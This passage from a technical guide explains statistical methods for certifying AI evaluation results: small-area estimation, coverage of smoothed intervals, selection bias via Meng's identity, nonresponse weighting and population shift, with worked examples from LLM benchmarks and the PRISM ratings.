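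1. The population and its date, any units with no chance of selection, and whether the claim covers all units or only the ungraded ones.
2. The definition and size of each subgroup, the date on which the auditor fixed the definitions, and the number of subgroups examined, including any that the report leaves out.
3. The exact version of the model, judge and thresholds that produced the intervals, any stored random numbers, and the number of earlier audits of the same system.
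4. The sampling design, with an inclusion probability for every unit on the list, and evidence that the auditor drew the sample separately from the calibration sample.
5. The number of units sampled and graded in each subgroup, before weighting, and the treatment of missing grades.
6. The weighted coverage, its standard error and the effective sample size.
7. The lower bound, the formula behind it, the confidence level, and whether that level applies to each subgroup separately or to all of them together.
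8. The stopping rule, if the auditor looked at results before the end.
9. The average width of the intervals in each subgroup.

For the 1,000 questions, the main result would read, "We estimate coverage at 90.6%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, from 100 hard and 100 easy graded questions. Using a normal approximation, coverage is at least 87.1% at 95% confidence."

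## Subgroups with too few labels

Suppose only 16 of the company's graded conversations are in Czech. Their mean grade is 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the 95% margin is about ±0.4. An interval from 3.3 to 4.1 is too wide to show whether Czech speakers get worse answers than other customers. The company can grade more Czech conversations, merge Czech with another language, publish no figure for Czech, or estimate the Czech mean with a model that also uses grades from the other languages.

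### Label more, merge or withhold

Grading more conversations is the only option that adds information about Czech itself, and it can take fewer labels than the usual formulas suggest. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 labels in a large subgroup but only 44 in a subgroup of 150 units, because of the finite-population correction. The company should draw the extra conversations at random and should decide how many to add before looking at the grades.

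If the company merges Czech with another language, a certificate for the merged group does not guarantee reliability for Czech alone. The company also has to decide whether to merge them before seeing the grades.

Statistical agencies have formal rules for when to withhold a figure. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) describes the rule that the main US health statistics agency applies to percentages.

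1. Withhold the estimate if the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30.
2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% Korn-Graubard interval. Withhold the estimate if the interval is at least 30 points wide, and publish it if the interval is at most 5 points wide.
3. For widths in between, withhold the estimate if the width is more than 130% of the estimate itself.

A statistician reviews estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, and estimates from surveys with too few clusters to estimate variance reliably. Publications must explain in a footnote why an estimate is missing.

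Thirty labels are often not enough under this rule. If a model gets 24 of 30 answers right, the interval is 31 points wide and the agency would withhold the score. With 25 right, the interval is 29 points wide and the agency would publish an accuracy of 83%. It would not publish the failure rate of 17%, because the interval's width is about 175% of that rate. The published accuracy would have a footnote warning that the failure rate may be unreliable. For an accuracy near 50%, the agency would need nearly 50 labels to publish the score.

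The rule protects readers from unstable estimates, but it is unnecessary for a valid lower bound. An evaluator who finds 12 correct answers out of 15 can certify an accuracy of at least 56% at 95% confidence. That bound may be too low to be useful, but it is as trustworthy as a 95% bound from 1,000 labels.

### The Fay-Herriot model

Small area estimation is the branch of survey statistics that borrows information across groups. Its standard model comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes for small places in the United States. According to *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014), they showed on real data that their estimates performed better than both direct estimates, which use only a group's own sample, and regression predictions.

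The model assumes that the direct estimate zᵢ for group i equals the true mean θᵢ plus sampling error with variance dᵢ. It also assumes that θᵢ equals a regression prediction, based on known facts about each group, plus a deviation with variance σ². The company could base the prediction on the judge's average score in each language.

This gives two sources of information about θᵢ, one with variance dᵢ and the other with variance σ². The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance:

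smoothed estimate = γᵢ · zᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · prediction, where γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ).

For Czech, dᵢ is 0.8²/16 = 0.04. Suppose the regression predicts 4.0 and languages typically deviate from their predictions by 0.1, so σ² is 0.01. The shrinkage weight γ is then 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the smoothed estimate is 0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.94. Its variance under the model is γdᵢ, so the margin falls from ±0.39 to ±0.18. The table shows how the effect weakens as the number of labels grows.

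| Labels | d | γ | Direct margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | ±0.39 | ±0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.61 | ±0.16 | ±0.12 |
| 400 | 0.0016 | 0.86 | ±0.08 | ±0.07 |

As the number of labels grows, γ approaches 1 and the smoothed estimate approaches the direct one, so the smoothed estimate converges to the truth even if the regression is wrong. When Czech has few labels, its estimate comes mostly from other languages.

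The calculation treats σ² and d as known, but in practice both are estimated. The evaluator estimates σ² from the scatter of the direct estimates around the regression beyond what sampling error explains, which is hard with only a few groups. The estimates of d are least reliable in the smallest groups. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, for example, the estimated d is zero and γ is 1, so the model doesn't smooth that group's estimate, even though the small sample makes smoothing important.

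### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano and colleagues replace the direct estimate in this model with the regression estimate, which already uses auxiliary information about every unit, such as a judge's scores. They call the result prediction-powered smoothing. The auxiliary information can reduce the sampling variance d within each group, and its group averages can improve the prediction toward which the model pulls each estimate.

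An extension uses benchmarks' task taxonomies. It models each task type's deviation as the sum of a deviation shared across its benchmark and one specific to that task type. The estimate for an algebra task then relies more on data from other mathematics tasks than from reading tasks. The model estimates a variance for each level of the taxonomy, so a level whose groups don't differ has almost no effect on the estimates.

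They tested both versions on 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using Microsoft's phi-4 model, whose answers to all the questions were known. The questions fall into 34 task types from five benchmarks. Each simulated sample contained 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type. Half of the task types had 25 labels or fewer, so the health agency's rule would have required withholding their scores.

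The researchers tried three auxiliaries. Two were the right and wrong answers of individual older models, one specialized in mathematics and the other a small generalist. The third was historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered each question correctly. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, averaged over 100 samples.

| Estimator | Mathematics model | Generalist model | Historical difficulty |
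|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no auxiliary | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Difference estimator | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Regression estimator | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| With taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The best result, an error of 5.9 points, is close to the 5.6 points that the direct estimator reached with twice as many labels. Pooling alone, using a Fay-Herriot model that pulled every task type toward one common average, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0. Switching to the regression estimate with historical difficulty reduced it to 7.2, adding each task type's average difficulty reduced it to 6.1, and adding the taxonomy reduced it to 5.9.

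The two older models predicted individual answers about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but the generalist model's averages were much more useful for comparing task types. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages misrepresented the differences between tasks. Two LLM judges with the same accuracy on single answers could also differ in how useful their averages are for comparing task types.

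The second study treated the PRISM dataset as the traffic of a deployed service. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. Combining the 21 models with three conversation types gave 63 subgroups, and the study sampled about 108 ratings from each. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. Its predictions correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the subgroup averages.

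The direct estimator had an error of 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Smoothing with the judge's scores reduced the error to 2.3, or to 1.9 with the taxonomy. Adding facts about each response, such as its length, reduced it to 1.5 without the taxonomy and 1.7 with it, so the taxonomy increased the error once the other information was good enough. In one sample that the paper examines in detail, the 95% intervals for the sparsest quarter of subgroups narrowed from an average of 15 points to 7.

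Part of this gain may not carry over to other services, because one of the added facts was whether the user had picked that response over the alternatives. A customer assistant that gives one answer at a time doesn't have this information. Users gave the responses they picked an average of 82 points and the others 54, while the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points.

### Choosing a model without the true answers

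The best version differed between the two studies, and an evaluator who has only a sample can't tell directly which has the smallest error, but can use cross-validation to compare them. The evaluator splits each subgroup's sample into five parts, fits a candidate estimator on four of them, and compares the result with the direct estimate from the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each part has been held out once, then scores the candidate by the average squared difference.

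This score is much too high because the direct estimate from a fifth of a small sample is very noisy. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, subtract the noise that comes from splitting the sample. They also warn against the popular method of leaving out one whole group at a time, which tests how well a model predicts groups without data and can reverse the correct ranking.

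A second bias remains after their correction. All five parts come from the same sample, so if that sample happens to contain unusually good Czech answers, every part tends to look too good. An estimator that follows the sample closely then appears more accurate than it is. The corrected score differs from the true mean squared error by an average of

d − 2 · Cov(direct estimate, candidate estimate).

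For the direct estimator, the covariance is d, so the score is too low by d. For a Fay-Herriot estimate, the covariance is about γd. In the Czech example, with many parts instead of five, the direct estimate has a true mean squared error of 0.04 but an average score of 0. The Fay-Herriot estimate has a mean squared error of 0.008, averaged over languages that fit the model, and a score of 0.032. The evaluator would pick the direct estimate because its score is lower, even though its mean squared error is five times as large.

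Dong and Li bound this bias and rank two candidates only if their scores differ by more than the bound. On PRISM, no pair could be ranked under this rule. Kawano and colleagues instead estimate the covariance and remove the bias.

Estimators chosen by the corrected score had an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 1.53 for the best candidate. Choosing by the uncorrected score worked equally well, but the corrected score was better at estimating the size of the error. It overstated the chosen estimator's error by 7% on average, while the uncorrected score was four times the true value. Splitting the budget evenly between fitting and checking samples gave an estimate 2.6 times the true value. A single corrected score can still be quite inaccurate. In the sample examined in detail, the chosen estimator scored 1.09, compared with an average error of 1.53.

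### What an average coverage of 94% means

On the leaderboard, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time for every estimator, and on PRISM 94% to 96% of the time. Each figure is the share of subgroups whose interval contained the true accuracy, averaged over 100 samples and, for PRISM, weighted by traffic. The appendices break coverage down by estimator, auxiliary and sample size, but not by subgroup. If the intervals covered 33 of the 34 task types in 97% of samples and the other in none, the average would still be 94%.

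The leaderboard average also leaves out some difficult cases. When a task type's sampled answers were all right or all wrong, the researchers dropped that task type from that sample's results. This affected an average of 0.6 of the 34 task types per sample. Direct intervals have zero width in such cases, and counting these intervals as misses would reduce the direct estimator's coverage from 93.5% to about 92%.

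Smoothing makes intervals for unusual subgroups likely to miss the true mean in sample after sample. Suppose the true Czech mean is 3.7 and the regression predicts 4.0. Over repeated samples, the smoothed estimate averages 0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.94, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The interval of ±0.18 around the estimate contains 3.7 only when the estimate falls below about 3.88, which happens in 5% of samples. A one-sided 95% lower bound from the same model would be above the true mean in about 99% of samples.

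*Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (Burris and Hoff, 2018) gives a formula for this coverage. The table applies it to several shrinkage weights, with distances from the prediction in units of σ.

| Shrinkage weight γ | At the prediction | 1σ away | 2σ away | 3σ away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 95% | 88% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 96% | 78% | 41% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 98% | 71% | 20% |
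| 0.2 | 100% | 99% | 65% | 5% |

If the model is right, coverage in each row averages 95% over all subgroups, since most lie close to their predictions. About one in 20 lies at least 2σ away, which would be about three of the 63 PRISM subgroups. In the sparsest quarter of those subgroups, smoothing narrowed the intervals from 12 points with the regression estimator to 7, which implies a γ of about (7/12)², or a third. A subgroup in that quarter that lies at least 2σ from its prediction could therefore have coverage of about 70% or lower. The existing simulations could test this, since 100 samples are enough to tell 70% from 95% in a single subgroup.

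Evaluators often break results down by subgroup to find subgroups that do worse than expected. For those subgroups, a smoothed score tends to be too high, and its interval is least reliable.

Even average coverage can miss its target if the model is slightly wrong. Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, simulated surveys of commuting in 164 Tuscan municipalities. Fay-Herriot intervals with a target of about 95% had average coverage between 86% and 99%, depending on the simulated population, although a significance test would not have rejected the regression. When the variance estimates ignored the design effect, coverage fell to between 65% and 69%.

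Zhang and Tuoto propose a conformal alternative. They center each interval halfway between the direct estimate and the regression prediction, and set its width from the gaps between the two in other municipalities. The method needs no variance estimates, and its average coverage was 95.1% in every population. The intervals were roughly 50% to 70% wider than the Fay-Herriot ones, and the guarantee still applies only to average coverage over municipalities.

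### Borrowing without losing subgroup coverage

Burris and Hoff offer a method that keeps 95% coverage in each group separately. A standard interval excludes a candidate value for a group's true mean if the direct estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below it, which splits the 5% chance of error evenly between the two sides. Any other split is equally valid, and the split can differ from one candidate value to the next. Their method uses the other groups to predict the mean, then chooses the splits that make the interval shortest when the prediction is good.

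In the extreme case, the interval excludes a candidate value above the prediction only if the direct estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors below that value, and excludes a candidate value below the prediction only if the direct estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above it. When the direct estimate matches the prediction, the interval shrinks from ±1.96 to ±1.645 standard errors. When the two disagree, the interval stretches toward the prediction and can be wider than the standard one. A bad prediction can therefore widen the interval, but it doesn't reduce coverage as long as the group's own data weren't used to make the prediction.

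These intervals were modestly narrower than direct ones, by 0.4% to 13% in simulations with known variances and by 23% to 26% on household radon measurements from 196 US counties, many with fewer than five homes. In the simulations, smoothed intervals were up to 39% narrower, but they lack the guarantee for each group. The method assumes normally distributed sampling errors, so it suits average grades better than the share of correct answers in a group of 15.

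### The dispute over models

Survey statisticians have long disagreed about how far to trust models. J. N. K. Rao, in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, defends design-based inference for large samples. He cites 1983 work by Hansen, Madow and Tepping in which small errors in a model caused serious problems. More data shrinks the margin of error but not the bias from a wrong model. But Rao sees a vital role for models in small groups, where direct estimates are unreliable or impossible. Hansen and his co-authors also accepted that models can be useful for small samples, according to *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular"* (2011).

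Roderick Little, a statistician who worked at the University of Michigan and the US Census Bureau, objects to this division of labor, which he calls "inferential schizophrenia" in *Calibrated Bayes, an Alternative Inferential Paradigm for Official Statistics*. One problem is that an extra label can make the published result less precise. If the company smooths only languages with fewer than 30 labels, a language with 29 labels gets a margin of ±0.16, while one with 30 gets ±0.29.

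Little also argues, in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, that design-based methods rely on models too, but less openly. The normal interval needs a large sample, and replacing it with a t interval assumes normally distributed outcomes. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works well only when outcomes are roughly proportional to inclusion probabilities. As an extreme case, Little uses a satirical story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, in which a circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh only Sambo, who is of average size. The circus statistician insists on a probability sample, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each other elephant 1 in 4,900. The estimator is unbiased, but every possible draw gives an absurd estimate. If they draw Sambo, the estimated total is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If they draw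 Jumbo, the largest, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Little would use Bayesian models throughout, provided that they include the strata, weights and clusters of the sampling design and that their intervals have about the stated coverage over repeated samples. These conditions bring the approach close to the design-based one. Little still wants probability samples, because they reduce the need for debatable assumptions.

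The second condition doesn't specify whether coverage has to be right on average or in each subgroup. Prediction-powered smoothing has the right average coverage in both of its tests. No interval that shrinks estimates in this way can guarantee the right coverage in each subgroup, because its coverage depends on how unusual the subgroup is. Average coverage is a reasonable standard for ranking task types or deciding where to collect more labels, but a certificate for Czech is a claim about Czech alone. The company can publish both a smoothed estimate of 3.94 for the Czech mean and a certified floor of 3.35, which is a one-sided t bound calculated from the 16 Czech grades.

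## Unknown selection probabilities and changed populations

The certified floor of 3.35 for Czech is valid only if the company knew the selection probabilities of its 16 graded conversations. If those 16 had been chosen because customers complained about them, the formula would give the same floor, and no one could tell from the grades that it was wrong. Guarantees can also fail when people decline to take part, the population changes after sampling, or a reader applies a result to questions or people not on the list the sample was drawn from.

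### Samples that select themselves

Kawano and colleagues also used the PRISM ratings to test the effect of self-selection. Users saw several responses, rated each one and picked one to continue with. The researchers made picked responses 0.54 times as likely to be sampled as rejected ones, much as feedback from a complaint button overrepresents bad answers. They analyzed each sample as if it were random and repeated the experiment 100 times. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true mean far less than 95% of the time.

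Picked responses had an average rating of 81.7, and rejected ones averaged 54.1. The sampling formula implies that picked responses made up about 38.6% of the population but only 25.3% of the sample, so the sample mean was about 3.7 points too low. The table shows the effect on a subgroup of average size, with 1,085 ratings, assuming the same 3.7-point bias and as much variation in ratings as in a typical subgroup.

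| Share sampled | Labels in the subgroup | Margin of error | Chance that the interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | ±7.1 | 83% |
| 10% | 109 | ±4.9 | 69% |
| 20% | 217 | ±3.3 | 41% |

A 5% sample of all 68,371 ratings has a margin of error below one point, so the interval almost never contains the true mean. Kawano and colleagues chose the strength of selection to match the bias of a typical online opt-in panel, so the experiment isn't an extreme case.

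The difference estimator corrects a judge's scores with errors from the same distorted sample, so the scores don't remove the bias. They would reduce it only from 3.7 points to about 3.0, because the judge barely distinguishes picked responses from rejected ones.

### Meng's identity

An identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why more data doesn't help. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The sample mean is the population average of sᵢyᵢ divided by the population average of sᵢ, so

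sample mean − true mean = [average(sᵢyᵢ) − average(sᵢ) · average(yᵢ)] / average(sᵢ).

The numerator is the covariance between selection and outcome across the N units of the population. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The outcome has standard deviation σ, and sᵢ has standard deviation √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Since the average of sᵢ is n/N, this simplifies to

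sample mean − true mean = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ.

The identity is exact for any sample, random or not, if the recorded outcomes are correct. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. Under simple random sampling, ρ averages zero over possible samples and has a typical size of 1/√(N − 1), which is about 0.004 for the PRISM population. In the biased 5% sample, ρ was 0.029 in magnitude, about 7.6 times the typical size, so the bias was about 7.6 standard errors.

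The bias divided by the usual standard error is about ρ√N, so the same correlation produces a bias of more standard errors in a larger population. In a subgroup of 1,085 ratings, a correlation of 0.029 produces a bias of only about one standard error, as in the first row of the table. An opt-in sample can therefore give a badly misleading interval for the headline score and less misleading ones for the subgroups, even though every estimate is off by the same number of points.

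The sample size n doesn't appear in ρ√N. If ρ stayed the same as the sample grew, the bias and the margin of error would shrink together, and coverage would stay equally bad. In the PRISM experiment, coverage gets worse as the sample grows, because the margin of error shrinks but the bias stays at 3.7 points. Picked responses keep 0.54 times the selection chance of rejected ones at every sample size, so the bias doesn't shrink and ρ rises to about 0.06 in a 20% sample.

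The identity also leads to an effective sample size that accounts for bias, which Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give as approximately

n/(N − n) · 1/ρ².

The biased 5% sample has an effective sample size of about 63, so its roughly 3,400 ratings give an estimate no more accurate than one from 63 random ratings. Quadrupling the sample doesn't raise the effective size. Kish's formula would give about 3,400, because it measures only how unequal the weights are.

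Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large pre-election survey, the correlation between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, reports from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. In states with more voters, Trump's actual vote share tended to fall further outside the survey's 95% intervals, as the √N in the formula predicts.

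In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object that the identity covers only estimates of a population average and omits measurement error. They were defending a large online COVID-19 survey, which they argue served its intended purposes well. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise concludes that such surveys may reveal comparative patterns even when their overall rates are wrong. If complaints always make an assistant look 4 points worse than it is, the company can still use them to see whether quality fell after an update. But the comparison fails if the update also changes who complains, for example by moving the complaint button.

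### What an opt-in sample can still support

ρ can't be calculated from the ratings alone, because it depends on the outcomes of units outside the sample. Comparing the sample with the full log can reveal part of the problem. In PRISM, this comparison would clearly show the shortage of picked responses. Weighting the picked and rejected responses back to their population shares would remove the bias, because the researchers made selection depend only on whether a response was picked. In a real complaint process, selection also depends on things the log doesn't record, such as how patient the customer is.

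*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses the identity and the actual election results to calculate ρ for each state and candidate in a 2024 US presidential poll. It also proposes a correction for use before an election. A company could similarly grade a random sample once, calculate ρ for its complaint data and use that value as a guide for later months. This assumes that the selection process stays the same.

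Without such a benchmark, the company can try a range of assumptions. Suppose customers chose to rate 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations, and 70% of those ratings were positive. The usual margin of error is about 2 points. The true share of satisfied customers would be 82% if unhappy customers were twice as likely to leave a rating, and 54% if happy customers were twice as likely. A claim that at least 60% are satisfied fails once happy customers are about 1.6 times as likely to rate, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. With no assumption about who leaves ratings, the true share could be anywhere between 7% and 97%.

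### Nonresponse and post-stratification

A company can sample customers at random and still get answers from only some of them. Suppose half of the 20,000 conversations were with new customers and half with returning ones. The company asks the customers in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for a rating, and 50 new and 250 returning customers reply. The new customers' average rating is 3.2 and the returning customers' is 4.2, so the unweighted average is 4.03.

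Post-stratification adjusts the weights so that each group counts for its known share of the population. Each new customer gets a weight of 10,000/50 = 200 and each returning one a weight of 10,000/250 = 40. The weighted average rating is 3.7. This estimate is right on average if, within each group, whether customers reply is unrelated to their ratings.

Even when that condition holds, the exact guarantee for prediction intervals becomes approximate, because the weights depend on who replied. If 49 new customers had replied, for example, each reply would have had a weight of 204 instead of 200.

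Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, showed that this costs surprisingly little coverage. Write q for a group's share of the population and m for its number of calibration units. Their method gives each unit in the group a weight of q/m and uses the smallest threshold at which the weighted share of scores reaches 1 − α. It leaves out the weight of the ungraded unit, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which group that unit belongs to. Coverage is at least

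1 − α − (the largest q/m of any group).

The proof relies on swapping a new unit with a calibration unit from its own group. These units are exchangeable, so the swap doesn't change the probability of coverage. Each swap replaces one score, which has weight q/m, so the new threshold is no lower than the original sample's weighted percentile at the level 1 − α minus the largest q/m. Averaging over all swaps gives the weighted share of the original scores at or below that percentile, which is at least the bound.

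In the example, q/m is 0.5/50 = 1% for new customers and 0.2% for returning ones. A 90% target therefore guarantees at least 89%, and the company can aim for 91% to guarantee 90%. Lei and Candès's earlier bound for estimated weights is much weaker. With ten equally large groups and 1,000 labels, it allows for a loss of about 4 percentage points, while the q/m bound allows for 0.1 points if each group has 100 labels.

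A single sparse group can still cause a large loss. Bhattacharyya and Barber proved that the bound can't be improved in general, because the smallest group's scores may lie right at the threshold. They expect the average group size to matter more in practice. The method treats all scores in a group without labels as infinite, so the threshold becomes infinite when such groups make up more than α of the population.

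The company may also have to estimate the group shares. If it does so from a separate random sample of units, the guarantee falls by a further 1/(sample size + 1), and the estimated shares replace q in the bound. For example, if the company checks 199 random conversations to see which customers are new, the guarantee falls by a further half a percentage point. The company doesn't have to grade these conversations, so the sample is usually cheap.

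This guarantee is for the population as a whole, so new customers would still need a threshold of their own.

### When response depends on more than a few groups

Post-stratification becomes impractical when response depends on many characteristics, because the groups become too small. Kawano and colleagues review three kinds of method that address this problem and also apply to opt-in samples.

Inverse probability weighting estimates each unit's chance of entering the sample, often by comparing the opt-in sample with a probability sample that recorded the same characteristics. It removes the bias if those estimates are right. Outcome modeling predicts everyone's outcome from their characteristics, and works if people with the same characteristics have similar outcomes whether or not they took part. Doubly robust methods combine the two and need only one of them to be right.

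In the PRISM experiment, the judge's scores would be a poor outcome model, but weighting by whether the user picked the response would work perfectly, so a doubly robust method using both would also succeed. However, an evaluator with only the biased ratings couldn't tell which method had worked. According to Kawano and colleagues, evaluators can't use the labeled data to validate assumptions about the selection process.

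The company can tell from response rates that new customers reply less often, but not whether unhappy new customers reply more often than happy ones. It can still calculate how much such a difference would matter. Only 30% of the sampled customers replied, so if nonrespondents would have rated half a point lower on average, the true mean is 0.35 points below the estimate. If the prediction intervals miss for 10% of respondents but 20% of nonrespondents, overall coverage is 83%. Getting ratings from a random subset of the nonrespondents would replace some of these assumptions with data, but only if most of that subset replied.

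### When the population has changed

A certificate for last month's conversations may not apply to this month's. Suppose the share of conversations on which the judge is doubtful rises from 20% to 40%, while its errors on each kind of conversation stay the same. The old threshold of 1.5 covers all the confident conversations but only half of the doubtful ones, so coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

The company can correct this without new grades. Each old grade for a doubtful conversation should count 0.4/0.2 = 2 times as much as before, and each grade for a confident one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times as much. In the evenly divided sample, the weight on doubtful conversations rises from 20 to 40, and the weight on confident ones falls from 80 to 60. The weighted 90% point is then 2.25, which covers 90% of the new conversations.

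Lee and colleagues developed a more general version for health surveys that stop measuring an outcome. They used American health survey data from 1999–2004 to predict LDL cholesterol levels in 2015–2020. Both surveys had measured LDL cholesterol, so the researchers could hide the later values and use them to check the predictions. The population had changed between the surveys, with the estimated Hispanic share, for example, rising from 14.8% to 18.0%. The older survey had also deliberately oversampled Hispanic people, who made up 32.6% of its unweighted sample.

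Their method has four steps.

1. Split the old records into a training part and a calibration part, and fit the predictor on the training part.
2. Estimate how common each demographic group is in the current population relative to the old sample.
3. Within each group, estimate how the distribution of other characteristics has changed. In the cholesterol study, these were total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and body mass index.
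4. Multiply the two ratios to get each old record's weight, and set the threshold at the weighted percentile of the calibration scores.

The crucial assumption is that the outcome depends on the recorded characteristics in the same way in both periods. This is unusually plausible for LDL cholesterol because laboratories often calculate it from total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and one other blood measurement. For the company, experts' grades must have the same relation to the judge's scores as before. An update to the judge, the assistant or the grading instructions could change that relation.

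Lee and colleagues assume random sampling and independent outcomes within each demographic group. They also assume that nonresponse depends only on the group, which they acknowledge could be false if people with a high body mass index skip the cholesterol test. They treated the survey as a single stratum because the public data lacked the geographic information needed to account for strata and clusters.

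### What the coverage bound allows

The coverage guarantee is the target minus a multiple of two error terms. The first is the average error in the estimated weights, in the stratum where that average is largest. The second comes from trying several kinds of prediction interval and keeping the shortest. This second term shrinks with the square root of the smallest stratum's sample size and is larger when some groups are much rarer in the old sample than in the current population.

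The weight error determines how fast the guarantee improves with more data. If the weights depend only on group membership, halving the error takes four times as much data. With three continuous characteristics, as in the cholesterol study, it takes slightly more than eight times as much, and with four, more than sixteen times. The bound contains unspecified constants, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate a certified floor.

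Lee and colleagues simulated surveys of 5,000 people with five demographic groups and four continuous characteristics, and compared their method with group-weighted conformal prediction at a target of 80% coverage. When the characteristics shifted within groups and some people were harder to predict than others, group weighting fell well short of the target, while their method came close. The pattern held when each group had its own threshold, with their method closer to 80% in every group. Both methods worked when only the group shares changed. They also worked when everyone was equally hard to predict, because the errors then had the same distribution in both periods.

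The experiment on real data involved predicting which of five clinical categories a person's LDL cholesterol fell into. With an 80% target, the new method covered 83.4% to 84.1% of people, depending on the predictor, compared with 85.8% to 86.4% for group weighting. The main results leave out coverage by subgroup because the samples in the 24 demographic groups were too small for stable estimates. The study therefore supports the method for the whole population but gives little evidence that a particular subgroup gets its promised coverage.

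The new log can show whether the mix of conversations has changed, but only new grades can show whether the relation between judge and experts has changed. Even a random sample of 50 new grades helps. If the intervals still cover 90%, there is only about a 2.5% chance that 10 or more of the 50 grades fall outside them. If coverage has dropped to 80%, that chance is about 56%, so treating 10 or more misses as a warning would catch a drop of that size slightly more than half the time.

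The company can also calculate how much change its intervals could tolerate. In the original population, the threshold of 1.5 is more than large enough to cover every confident conversation. If all the judge's errors grew by half, coverage would fall only from 90% to about 87%. Coverage is much more sensitive to a rise in the share of doubtful conversations, so the company should watch that share most closely.

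### Questions nobody wrote and people nobody asked

The earlier formula for extending a benchmark result to a larger pool of questions assumes that the benchmark is a random draw from that pool. Benchmark developers usually write or collect their questions in some other way, so the formula doesn't justify extending a result on a mathematics benchmark to all the mathematics problems users might ask.

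The evaluator can still work out a worst case. Suppose a certificate guarantees at least 75% accuracy on the listed questions, and a fifth of real requests are of kinds the list doesn't cover. If the listed questions fairly represent the other four-fifths, overall accuracy could be as low as 0.8 × 75% = 60%, which assumes that every uncovered request is answered wrongly. The answers to the listed questions can't narrow that range, but the evaluator can narrow it by collecting a random sample of real requests, which replaces the old list with a more relevant one.

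Ratings have the same limitation when the claim extends to new people. PRISM's 68,371 ratings came from 1,500 people, or about 46 each, so each person's ratings form a cluster. The table shows 95% margins for the average rating under three designs. It assumes a standard deviation of 29 points, which Meng's identity implies for the biased sample, and an illustrative correlation of 0.2 between ratings from the same person. It also assumes that everyone gave the same number of ratings.

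| Ratings used | Number of ratings | Margin for the recorded ratings | Margin for people in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of ratings | 6,837 | ±0.65 | ±0.95 |
| All ratings from a random 150 people | about 6,837 | ±2.05 | ±2.16 |
| All ratings | 68,371 | 0 | ±0.68 |

The first two designs use the same number of ratings, but sampling people makes the margin for the recorded ratings about three times as wide. The design effect is 1 + 44.6 × 0.2, or about 9.9.

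For a claim about people in general, the margin is ±0.68 even with the complete dataset, and only adding more people can reduce it. If the evaluator treated all 68,371 ratings as independent, the margin would be ±0.22, about a third of what it should be. The wider margin is valid only if the 1,500 people are a random sample of the people the claim is about. If they are volunteers, the margin does not account for selection bias.

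The evaluator can detect part of this problem from the ratings if the data include an identifier for each person. They can then estimate how much people differ and calculate the margin from one total per person. Without identifiers, the evaluator can report margins for several plausible correlations. Using all the ratings, the margin for people in general is ±0.51 with a correlation of 0.1 and ±0.82 with a correlation of 0.3. The evaluator cannot calculate from the recorded ratings how people outside the sampled population would have rated the same answers.
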